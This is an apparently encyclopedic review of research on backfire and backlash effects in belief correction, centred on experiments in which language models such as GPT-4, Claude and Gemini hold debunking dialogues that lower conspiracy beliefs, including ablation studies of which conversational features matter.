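# Belief change without backlash in conversations with language models

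## What backlash means and how it is measured

Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, try to change people's beliefs. Typically a participant rates a belief, exchanges a few messages with a model that argues for one position, and then rates the belief again. These conversations have lowered belief in conspiracy theories for weeks or months and shifted views on public policy, with little sign that they make people hold their original views more strongly. For much of the 2010s, by contrast, many scholars and journalists believed that people cling to their beliefs more strongly when they meet facts that contradict their politics.

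Backlash covers backfire, reactance and lasting distrust of the source. The following example shows how these differ from one another and from two milder outcomes, discounting and polarization. A town council wants to close the high street to cars, and a campaigner goes door to door arguing for the closure. Residents rate their support on a scale from 0 to 100 points.

- **Backfire.** Residents who hear the campaigner drop from 40 to 35 on average, while similar residents whom nobody visited stay at 40. The message has moved people's belief away from what it argues for, compared with a control group, that is, comparable people who did not receive the message.
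- **Reactance.** One resident bristles because the campaigner seems to be taking the decision out of his hands. Reactance is this irritation and resistance. He may shut the door on her and still find himself 3 points more favourable the next day.
- **Discounting.** Another resident learns that a bus company pays the campaigner. She gives the arguments less weight and moves up 1 point where she would have moved 6. The effect shrinks towards zero without reversing.
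- **Polarization.** People who began on opposite sides end further apart than they started. If opponents go from 30 to 32 and supporters from 70 to 80, the gap has grown from 40 to 48 points, and nobody has backfired.

Researchers often observe backfire but can only guess whether reactance caused it. In a hospital trial of health labels on vending machines, a label meant to cut consumption raised sales, but only for credit-card purchases at the emergency-department machine. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* offers reactance as one of three possible explanations.

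In paired AI advocacy, two AIs, or two runs of one AI, argue opposite sides of a question to the same person. Backlash would matter here because listeners who turned against the advocate that pressed them harder, or who came to distrust both, would form beliefs based more on annoyance than on the arguments.

### The search for backfire

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet briefly described backlash in 1944, noting that a few people resented a message and moved in the opposite direction. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler made the idea famous in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some of the articles also included a paragraph correcting it. The students then said how much they agreed with the politician's claim.

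The first round, in autumn 2005, had 130 participants. The article quoted President Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, and the correction described an official report that had found no Iraqi stockpiles. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% without the correction to 13% with it. A second round in spring 2006, with 197 participants, tested the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. Among conservatives, 36% agreed without the correction and 67% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who mentally argue hard against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their old view.

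These figures come from few people. In a group of 33 split between two versions of an article, the doubling depends on the answers of four or five students. The spring round also included a simplified version of the Iraq test, in which the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. A correction about stem cell research changed the beliefs of centrists and conservatives but left those of liberals roughly the same, and an experiment on the war in Afghanistan found no notable effect. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) counted backfire in two of the five experiments and complained that press coverage had turned "can sometimes" into a general law.

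Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, followed the 2010 template on a far larger scale, with five experiments, more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues. They reused the original article about Bush and Iraq and added others, including one on Hillary Clinton's claim that twice as many Americans worked in solar power as in oil. No correction triggered backfire. Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that the pair had chosen their issues expecting to find backfire. Wood added that they had run experiments at the height of the presidential primaries, with the most controversial speakers and statements they could get.

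Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, testing evidence and arguments in general, not only corrections. They analysed supporters and opponents of each policy separately because theories of backfire predict that it occurs among people whose existing opinion the message contradicts.

- On gun control, 2,122 people from a nationally representative American sample took part, days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Of these, 1,392 saw graphs from a fictitious academic article, and the other 730 formed a control group that saw none. Most effects were close to zero. The clearest was that evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by 7 to 8 percentage points among people who already favoured them.
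- On the minimum wage, 1,169 online participants each watched two videos, which argued for a rise, argued against one, or did neither. Views moved with the videos.
- On the death penalty, 686 online participants read two invented research reports on whether executions deter crime. Going from two reports that denied deterrence to two that supported it raised belief in deterrence by about one step on a seven-step scale, among supporters and opponents of capital punishment alike.

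In Guess and Coppock (2020), 23 of 24 estimated effects ran in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected several figures but left the conclusions unchanged. The death penalty experiment is informative because it adapted a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, the classic report of polarization, in which students on both sides read the same mixed evidence and said they had become more extreme. The 1979 study gave all its students mixed evidence, so it had no comparison group.

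Backfire still appears in the literature. Cook and BaerbelW (2020), in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide for people who correct misinformation, say that it occurs "only occasionally". More recently, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, a study of short clips that teach viewers to spot manipulation, reported small adverse effects, including a greater willingness to share certain manipulative content. These effects count as backfire only in a looser sense than the one above, because the study did not measure movement away from a claim that someone had argued for.

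If corrections seldom backfire, false beliefs must last for other reasons. Nyhan argues that corrections help a little but their effect fades, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claims. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also often fail to reach the people who saw the false claim. Only 3% of Americans who read a rebutted article on an untrustworthy site before the 2016 election also read the fact-checkers' rebuttal. For the experiments on conspiracy dialogues, producing belief change that lasts is a harder test than avoiding backlash.

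### Why a rise in belief is not yet backfire

A person may rate a claim higher after a message against it for reasons other than backlash. The news may have changed, reading the claim twice may have made it feel truer (the illusory truth effect), or the person may have answered a little differently the second time. A control group answers the same questions at the same times without receiving the message. If people are assigned to the groups at random, everything except the message should affect both groups alike, and the difference between them is the message's effect.

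Guess and Coppock put this formally. Write Y_i(message) for the rating that person i would give after the message, and Y_i(control) for the rating that the same person would give without it. The effect on that person is

τ_i = Y_i(message) − Y_i(control),

and person i backfires if τ_i points away from what the message argues for. Nobody can observe both ratings in one person, so no experiment of this kind can pick out an individual and say that he backfired. What random assignment does deliver is the average of τ_i: the mean rating in the message group minus the mean rating in the control group.

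Counting the participants whose ratings rise can suggest backlash where there is none. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conversation with an AI arguing against a false belief lowers everyone's actual belief in it by exactly 10 points. Ratings are noisy, because people click carelessly or feel a little different that day. If the noise in the change scores (the rating afterwards minus the rating before) follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, a participant's rating rises whenever the noise exceeds +10 points, or 0.67 standard deviations above its average. This happens for about 25% of participants, though nobody's actual belief grew stronger. In a control group with the same noise and no actual change, about half would show a rise.

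Researchers can reduce measurement noise by asking more questions. If they averaged four questions whose errors were unrelated, the noise would halve to 7.5 points, and the share of participants whose belief appeared to rise would drop to about 9%.

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) considered whether unreliable measures could explain the backfires reported in older studies. The review covered 31 studies with 72 outcome measures, according to *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022). Half of the measures were single questions, but these accounted for 81% of the reported backfires. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, which failed to reproduce an earlier backfire from vaccine corrections, used several questions per outcome because single questions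 tend to be less reliable.

The 2022 paper then tested the suspicion directly. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 online participants, people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, such as that Marmite is mostly meat. One group read a correction after each claim, and both groups rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, 24% of ratings in the uncorrected group rose by two points or more, against 13% in the corrected group. In the second, the figures were about 25% and 14%, after swapping back two numbers that the paper's text evidently transposes. No claim had a significantly higher rate of rises with a correction than without one. The less closely the uncorrected group's two ratings of a claim agreed, the more often ratings of that claim rose after a correction (correlations across claims of −0.61 and −0.73). Rises were no more common for claims that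 people thought important or believed strongly, although the usual theory of backfire predicts that they would be. Participants came from an ordinary online panel, so committed believers may still behave differently.

### The dispute over science misinformation

The choice of comparison is also behind a dispute over whether corrections of false scientific claims work at all. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded in a 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) report its pooled effect as d = 0.11 (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, and attribute the null result to "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types".

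The studies in the summary made one or both of two comparisons. Suppose that people rate a claim at 30 points before they hear it argued, at 50 after a misleading article, and at 40 after a correction. The *correction effect* is the fall of 10 points from 50 to 40. The *persistence effect* is the 10 points of false belief that remain above the original 30. Chan and Albarracín reversed the sign of the persistence effects and pooled them with the correction effects. In this example, +10 and −10 average out at zero, although the correction undid half of the article's effect. If the correction had brought people down only to 45, the average of +5 and −15 would be −5. Chan and Albarracín describe a negative value as backfire, which differs from the definition above, since in this example the correction still lowered belief.

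Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling the two comparisons. Only 28% of the experiments supplied both, so choosing one would have discarded data. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Weak corrections seemed to be missing from one set of results and weak persistence from the other, and pooling the two gave a more balanced picture. They say they never claimed corrections have no effect, and they estimate the correction effect alone at d = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50).

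Butler and colleagues are right that 0.39 is the relevant number for whether a correction lowers belief compared with leaving the false claim standing, though it is probably somewhat too high, given the bias that Chan and Albarracín detected. The pooled figure measures whether corrections remove more false belief than they leave behind, and the two amounts are roughly equal. The two teams also disagree about how much harm the 2023 study did. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers cited it as evidence that corrections barely work, while Chan and Albarracín reread the same papers and counted six.

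### What an average can hide

A message can shift beliefs in the intended direction on average and still backfire for a minority, and an average effect of zero can hide two groups moving in opposite directions. In Nyhan and Reifler's first Iraq experiment, for example, the correction had no significant effect on the students as a whole because it lowered the false belief among the very liberal and raised it among conservatives.

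The invented conversation would still lower belief by 10 points on average if belief truly fell by 15 points for 80% of people and truly rose by 10 points for the other 20%. With the same noise as before, about 28% of participants would rate the belief higher afterwards, only slightly more than the 25% who did so when nobody backfired. The standard deviation of the change scores is a better clue, since it would rise from 15 to about 18. But the average and standard deviation would be the same if belief fell by 20 points for half of the people and did not change for the other half. In that case nobody would have backfired, yet even more people, about 30%, would appear to have done so.

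Researchers have to guess in advance who might react badly, usually by party, ideology or strength of prior belief, and compare those people with their own control group. A researcher who tries enough subgroups will find one that seems to backfire. If twenty subgroups with no real effect are tested at the usual 5% threshold, on average one will look significant. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that backfire in defence of a worldview has turned up only in subgroup analyses, and not in the same subgroups each time. A subgroup result deserves much more trust if the researchers named the group before they collected the data.

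Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their subgroup averages can show that some people backfired but cannot show that nobody did. They therefore also checked the spread of opinions. In the death penalty experiment, opinions were no more spread out among people who read one report on each side than among people who read two inconclusive reports. In the minimum wage experiment, one pairing of a video for a rise with a video against it left opinions significantly more spread out than neutral videos did. This result is relevant to how opposing messages combine, but the data cannot show whether some viewers backfired or some merely moved further than others.

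## Experiments with people who believe a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. Many psychologists have argued that people believe such theories to satisfy a need, such as certainty or control, and that evidence therefore does little to change their minds. On that view, believers should be the group most likely to harden against a correction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested a different explanation in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, September 2024). They suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can miss whatever convinced a particular person. A language model can draw on facts about almost any subject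 and tailor its answer to the reasons the person has just given.

### One conversation, step by step

The researchers ran two main experiments with American adults from an online panel. A participant in the first, in January 2024, went through these steps:

1. The participant rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain, and then did an unrelated task.
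2. They described in their own words a conspiracy theory that they found credible, and on the next page the evidence or events that had convinced them.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, condensed their answer into one sentence, and they rated how confident they were that the sentence was true, again from 0 to 100.
4. Chance sent 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a control chat. In the debunking dialogue the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant out of the belief. The two exchanged three rounds of messages. The control chat had the same format but concerned the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs or cats make better pets.
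5. The participant rated the same sentence and the 15 theories again.
6. The researchers contacted the participant about ten days later and again after two months, and repeated the questions.

The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average, and many of the model's replies ran to hundreds of words. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes a later run of the same procedure, in which the model pointed out that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. That answers a specific reason for doubting the landings, which is that a flag should not fly where there is no air.

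The second experiment dropped the opening list of 15 theories, in case it had suggested theories to participants. It also blocked copying and pasting, to stop participants from using a chatbot to write their answers.

The analysis covered only people who had described a real conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or higher out of 100. Some of them will have given a slightly higher rating than they normally would, and such people tend to give a lower one the second time even without persuasion. The control chat shows how large that drop is. The selection also makes backfire harder to see. Someone who starts at 100 cannot go any higher, so the rating cannot show whether the most certain believers became more entrenched. Their answers to questions about other theories or what they intend to do are more informative.

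### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 Science attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of problems while a journal looks into them. According to Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, some of the paper's figures were hard to reproduce from the public data. When the authors investigated, they found that their analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the published dataset. They sent Science a corrected analysis from the raw data and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

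The accepted manuscript already gave inconsistent counts of the people who qualified for the first experiment. Its results section reports 72.2% of 1,055, or about 762, while its methods section gives 774.

In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) added corrected data to the paper's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The screened samples now contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The number of believers given in the 2024 abstract was 2,190.

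The main findings are the same in the archive's revised summary. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. The 2024 manuscript's estimates for particular groups and outcomes predate the correction, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effects.

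In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello predicted that none of the conclusions would change. Nyhan, whose 2010 experiments made the backfire effect famous, said in the same article that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. An outside replication is stronger evidence here than the original team's reanalysis because it does not depend on the faulty dataset.

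### How far belief fell, and for how long

A 20% reduction is relative to a person's starting rating, so someone who rated their theory at 80 would end at about 64, less sure but still on the "true" side of the scale. The 2024 manuscript reports that belief fell about 17 points more than in the control chat in the first experiment and about 12 points more in the second.

The 2026 replication in *Just the Facts* collected new data using GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Among 336 people who had the debunking dialogue, average belief fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. Among 203 people who chatted about an unrelated topic, it fell 1.4 points, so drift explains only a small part of the change. In an earlier run for the same paper, which used a GPT-4 model and had no unrelated chat for comparison, belief fell 10.9 points from the same starting level.

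In the first 2024 experiment, people's belief in their theory did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed they had all returned to their original belief, a difference of about 13 points from the control group remained.

Corrections do not usually last this long. The effect of releasing Barack Obama's birth certificate, for example, had disappeared by the next year. Costello and colleagues think the change lasted because participants worked through the arguments instead of reacting to surface cues, such as who was speaking. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not observe what people were thinking. The comparison with Obama's birth certificate is also loose, because politicians kept repeating the claim that he was born abroad, while many of the theories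 in the experiment were old and may not have come up again within two months.

### Other beliefs and intentions

The debunking dialogue was about one theory, but participants in the first experiment also rated their belief in 15 others. Average belief in these fell by about 3 points after the dialogue, while in the control group it rose by 1 to 2 points. Two months later, average belief in the debunking group was still about 2.5 points below its starting level.

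Ratings of other theories fell more when the participant had already believed them, by about 9 points compared with 3 in the control group. Two months later the two groups still differed by about 5 points. If people had resented the AI's attack on their theory and clung to their other beliefs, these ratings should have risen, or at least fallen less than in the control group.

In the second experiment, participants said they were more willing after the debunking dialogue to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with others who believed it. Few had planned to join a protest in support of the theory before the dialogue, and the 2024 analysis detected no clear change in that intention.

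A good remedy for false beliefs would not also lower belief in true ones. In about 1% of cases, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the American government's MK Ultra programme. Belief in these conspiracies did not fall significantly, and the change differed significantly from the change for other theories, though so few people were involved that the estimate is very imprecise. A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers also reviewed 128 claims the model made in a set of representative conversations, and rated 127 true and one misleading.

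### The most convinced believers

Backfire, if it exists, should appear among people for whom the theory matters most. Costello and colleagues asked participants how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. The effect was smallest among those who chose the top of the scale, whose belief fell about 6 points more than that of comparable people in the control group. The interval around that estimate ran from almost zero to about 11 points, which is consistent with a very small effect but not with backfire on average.

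Among participants in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed virtually all of the 15 theories, belief still fell by about 9 points. The researchers also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of characteristics, such as age, trust in institutions and the importance of the belief, that predict a larger or smaller effect. The estimated effect was a fall in belief for every profile, ranging from about 7 points to about 21.

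The 2026 replication looked at several other people who might have resisted.

- **Importance.** Belief fell by 9.8 points more than in the control group among people who rated their theory very or extremely important, and by 14.7 points more among everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant.
- **Friends and family.** Participants whose close contacts mostly shared the theory still moved 7.3 points more than their counterparts in the control group.
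- **Earlier arguments.** People who had already heard counterarguments and found them weak moved less than others.
- **Party.** The estimated effect was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, but the uncertainty around this figure included zero.

Trust in AI had a clearer influence. Costello and colleagues pooled their 2026 replication with the two 2024 experiments, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI technologies on a seven-step scale before the conversation. The effect was about 2 points larger for each step up in trust. People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points, with no sign of a reversal.

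Participants in the 2024 study who later described themselves as open to changing their minds had also changed their beliefs more. But they answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led them to see themselves as open-minded.

These averages count against the idea that committed believers as a group move the wrong way, though a few individuals still might.

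### Theories about events a week old

A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to a theory about the moon landings, but it has almost nothing to draw on for a theory about last week's news. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the procedure days after each of two shootings in the United States, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The paper has since appeared in the journal PNAS, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

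Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of a nationally representative US sample had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. Little was public about the gunman, who had left no manifesto, so the researchers put a digest of news reports in the model's instructions. The digest separated confirmed facts and debunked rumours from unanswered questions, such as the gunman's motive. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, held at least five rounds of conversation with each participant in the debunking group. A second group read 15 sourced facts about the event, and a third debated cats and dogs with the AI. An AI classifier identified the people who held a conspiratorial view, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment.

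Participants rated their belief in their own theory before and after. Belief fell by about 7 points more in the debunking group than in the cats-and-dogs control group in the experiment after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more in the one after the Kirk assassination. The list of facts lowered belief by only about a point more than the control in each experiment. Agreement that there had been a cover-up fell by about as much as belief in the person's own theory.

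These effects are roughly half as large as those for long-established theories. The studies differed in several ways, including the model, the scarcity of evidence and how sure people were at the start, so it is unclear which one explains the gap. The researchers had expected scarce evidence to be the obstacle, but the model adapted to it. In the Trump conversations, it used facts and logic less and more often urged people to wait for better information, asked them questions and directed them to reliable sources. In the conversations about the Kirk assassination, when more was known, its arguments were much like those about older theories.

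In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Seven of those people were among the 1,042 believers. Leaving these conversations out did not meaningfully change the immediate results.

No group clearly moved the wrong way in either experiment. Republicans held the conspiratorial views more strongly at the start, but there was no reliable evidence that the dialogue worked differently by party. People who were more convinced at the outset moved somewhat further than others in the Kirk experiment, but not in the Trump experiment. Support for political violence, which the researchers measured only after the Kirk assassination, was low and no different after the debunking dialogue than after the chat about pets. The dialogue raised trust in the official account of the Kirk assassination but not in that of the Trump shooting, for which there was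 hardly any official explanation at the time.

The evidence of later effects is mixed. In both cases, the researchers followed up by asking about a new event rather than the original one, to find out whether people had become more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Of the 462 believers whose group was recorded, 270 answered questions about this new incident. Compared with the control group, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48), and about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know it (0.52). For example, if 40% of the control group held the second view, about 26% of the debunking group would hold it. The researchers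 did not register their plan for the Trump study in advance.

The follow-up to the Kirk study took place a month after the first conversation, following a mass shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, and included 872 believers. Belief in conspiracy theories about the church shooting was almost the same in both groups, differing by 0.5 points (interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower after the debunking dialogue, but this difference was barely significant and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

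They also registered a second method to estimate how much of each person's immediate change reappears later. About 12% reappeared in beliefs about the church shooting and 19% in other conspiracy beliefs. Someone whose belief in a Kirk theory fell by 10 points more than expected would be about 1 point lower on the church shooting. This method does not rely on random assignment. Easily swayed people, for example, might have changed more in the conversation and also answered the later survey differently for unrelated reasons. Costello and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive. The larger and better-prepared follow-up found no effect on beliefs about the new event, so the halved odds after the Trump shooting need a replication before anyone relies on them.

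### Antisemitic theories, elections and health

Some conspiracy theories are tied to hostility towards a group of people, so believers might see a correction as taking sides with that group. In a preregistered experiment, 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk their belief, or were in one of two control conditions. The debunking dialogue lowered belief substantially compared with the controls. Participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. A theory in which people defend their worldview against attack would predict the opposite.

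Claims of election fraud are a test of partisan loyalty, but *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports that conversations tailored to the person's belief reduced inaccurate election denial. Likewise, in the 2024 experiments, belief fell about 11 points more than in the control group among people whose theory was fraud in the 2020 presidential election. This was somewhat less than the overall effect in either experiment. The effect was similar for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. Belief fell significantly for all but one of the 12 most common types of theory.

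In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories about health. None of these researchers belongs to the group behind the original paper, so their result is outside confirmation that chatbots can lower such beliefs.

### People who left and people who still believed

Participants who feel pressed may close the browser before giving a second rating, so reactance need not show up in the ratings. After the Trump shooting, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, compared with three in the chat about pets and none in the group that read facts. The debunking group was only twice the size of each of the others, so its participants were far more likely to leave. After the Kirk assassination, 28 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, 12 out of the unrelated chat and three out of the facts group. The dropout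 rates for the two kinds of conversation were nearly the same. In the 2026 replication, 5.1% left the debunking dialogue and 2.4% left the unrelated chat.

Irritation is one possible reason people left, and it fits the Trump figures best, since both conversations had the same format and only one challenged people's beliefs. The people who left that experiment did not differ reliably in demographics or prior belief from those who stayed, and they reported slightly more trust in AI.

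Dropout cannot have hidden an average backfire effect. If all 18 people who left the debunking dialogue in the replication had become completely certain of their theory, a rise of about 20 points each, the average fall in belief would have shrunk from 14.6 points to about 12.9. The researchers' own analyses used the milder assumption that people who left had not changed their minds, and the effects remained.

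A more serious objection to the headline results is that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the replication, 23.1% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. More than three quarters therefore still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. Many people's ratings did not change at all. In the other 2026 experiment, across all the versions in which the AI could use evidence, 584 people explained why their rating had fallen and 474 explained why it had stayed the same or risen. The 474 include everyone whose rating stayed the same, so they can't be used as a count of backfire.

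Costello and colleagues read the same 23% as a sign that many firm believers respond to evidence when it addresses their reasons. The two readings are compatible. A conversation of a few minutes that leaves about one believer in four doubting has a large effect by the standards of corrections, but most believers still hold the theory afterward. The share who changed their minds doesn't show whether the conversations caused backlash, because people can remain believers without becoming more convinced.

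It is less clear whether the results hold for people who would never join such a study. Participants were paid American survey-takers. They signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the experiments did not attract only people who already had doubts. But members of groups organised around a theory are probably rare on survey panels, and Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

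## Experiments that remove one ingredient at a time

In the debunking dialogues, believers spent several minutes with an AI that was well informed, polite and, according to their instructions, neutral. Any of these qualities might have changed their minds, and the answer affects the risk of backlash. If people were persuaded because the AI seemed friendly and impartial, an AI that openly argues for one side might lose its influence or provoke resistance. If the evidence persuaded them, arguing openly should do less harm. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues reran the dialogue in several versions, each with one feature removed or changed, to see which changes made belief fall by less.

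### Why believers might give way

The evidence itself may persuade people, since the AI can answer each person's reasons, whereas a human debunker knows the counterarguments to only a few theories. If that is the explanation, believers change their minds for the ordinary reason that they have learned something relevant.

Some people might instead accept the AI's verdict without weighing its arguments because they see computers as more objective than humans. Or a friendly conversation may lower people's guard, because the AI does not judge them and can keep answering their objections.

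The survey may also have made a small change look large. Participants wrote out their evidence before they first rated their belief, which may have affected that rating. The sentence they rated also tended to include their evidence. In an invented example, the sentence might be "The moon landings were faked, because the flag waves." Someone who learned that a rod held the flag out might lower the rating because the reason was wrong, and still think the landings were faked.

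### The two experiments

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. The second, the 2026 replication, had 903 participants. The last column of the table covers only people who began above the midpoint of the scale.

| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) | Ended below the midpoint |
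|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Baseline dialogue | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Inform only | The AI sets out the evidence, with no instruction to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Short replies | The AI keeps its messages as short as it can | 137 | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Debate framing | Participants read that they will debate the AI | 131 | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Shorter statement | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 19.0% |
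| Earlier rating | Participants rate their belief before explaining their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No facts | The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Baseline dialogue | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | The AI writes one tailored message and the exchange ends | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat | The conversation is about pets, firefighters or medicine | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

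The eighth version in the first experiment announced the AI's aim in advance, and its effect did not clearly differ from the baseline.

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the baseline, but the first experiment could reliably detect only large differences. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the baseline and another version only if the gap was at least about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that each of the other six versions kept at least half of the effect, a standard they describe as lenient. The experiment could easily have missed a feature that contributed 2 or 3 points.

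The first experiment had no unrelated chat for comparison, so its figures also include some drift. The best available estimate of that drift is the 1.4 points from the second experiment.

The two changes to the survey suggest that the way belief was measured did not produce the effect. When the rated sentence left out the participant's evidence, belief fell by 13.3 points, so people were not merely conceding that one of their reasons was wrong. Participants who rated their belief before explaining it started at 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the baseline group, a difference that could be due to chance.

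### Taking away the facts

In the version without facts, the researchers told the model to persuade people without using counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. It still had to make clear its position that the theory was false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. It told someone who believed the moon landing was a hoax that the effort and dreams behind the landing revealed a lot about humanity. It compared theories about the Kennedy assassination to a game of telephone, in which a story changes as people pass it on.

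Some people's beliefs still changed a lot. One participant's belief that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs fell from 85 to 10. But the average fall was only 3.8 points, and drift probably explains more than a third of that.

This result is hard to explain by deference. In both versions, participants talked to the same AI, described to them as neutral, and it told them that their theory was false. If its verdict had been enough to change their minds, belief should have fallen by about as much as in the baseline. It is also unlikely that people were mostly telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since that pressure was present in both versions.

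However, the instructions ruled out reasoning of any kind, not only facts, and dropped a phrase from the baseline instructions that asked the model to build its case on the participant's own reasoning. When participants explained their ratings afterwards, 24% of those in this version complained that the AI had strayed off topic or engaged superficially, compared with 4% in the other versions. Some of the lost effect may therefore come from the AI seeming evasive. The experiment supports the claim that people need arguments that respond to them, but it can't isolate how much the facts in those arguments contribute.

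### What kind of evidence works

Costello and colleagues then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, which fell into five groups. Each standard deviation increase in the use of factual and reasoned rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy had no clear association with belief change.

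The researchers planned these analyses after collecting the data, and they did not randomly assign the strategies the AI used in each conversation. For example, the AI may argue more factually when a theory is easy to refute. The estimates may also be too large. The researchers' model predicted that the version without facts would lose about 16 points because of the change in strategies, but it lost only about 8 in that analysis.

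In a second analysis, the researchers had AI models extract the factual claims from every message and sort them by type. The number of specific, checkable claims in a conversation had no relation to how far belief fell. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of logical claims was associated with a further 1.5-point fall in belief. One such claim was that faking the moon landing would have meant thousands of people keeping a secret for over 50 years. A larger share of moral or political claims was associated with smaller falls.

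The relevance of evidence seems to matter more than its quantity, at least above some minimum. The short replies used half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life, 15 sourced facts that did not respond to the reader's own reasons barely changed anyone's beliefs. Pennycook told MIT's Sloan business school, in connection with the 2024 study, that evidence matters more than the researchers had thought "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

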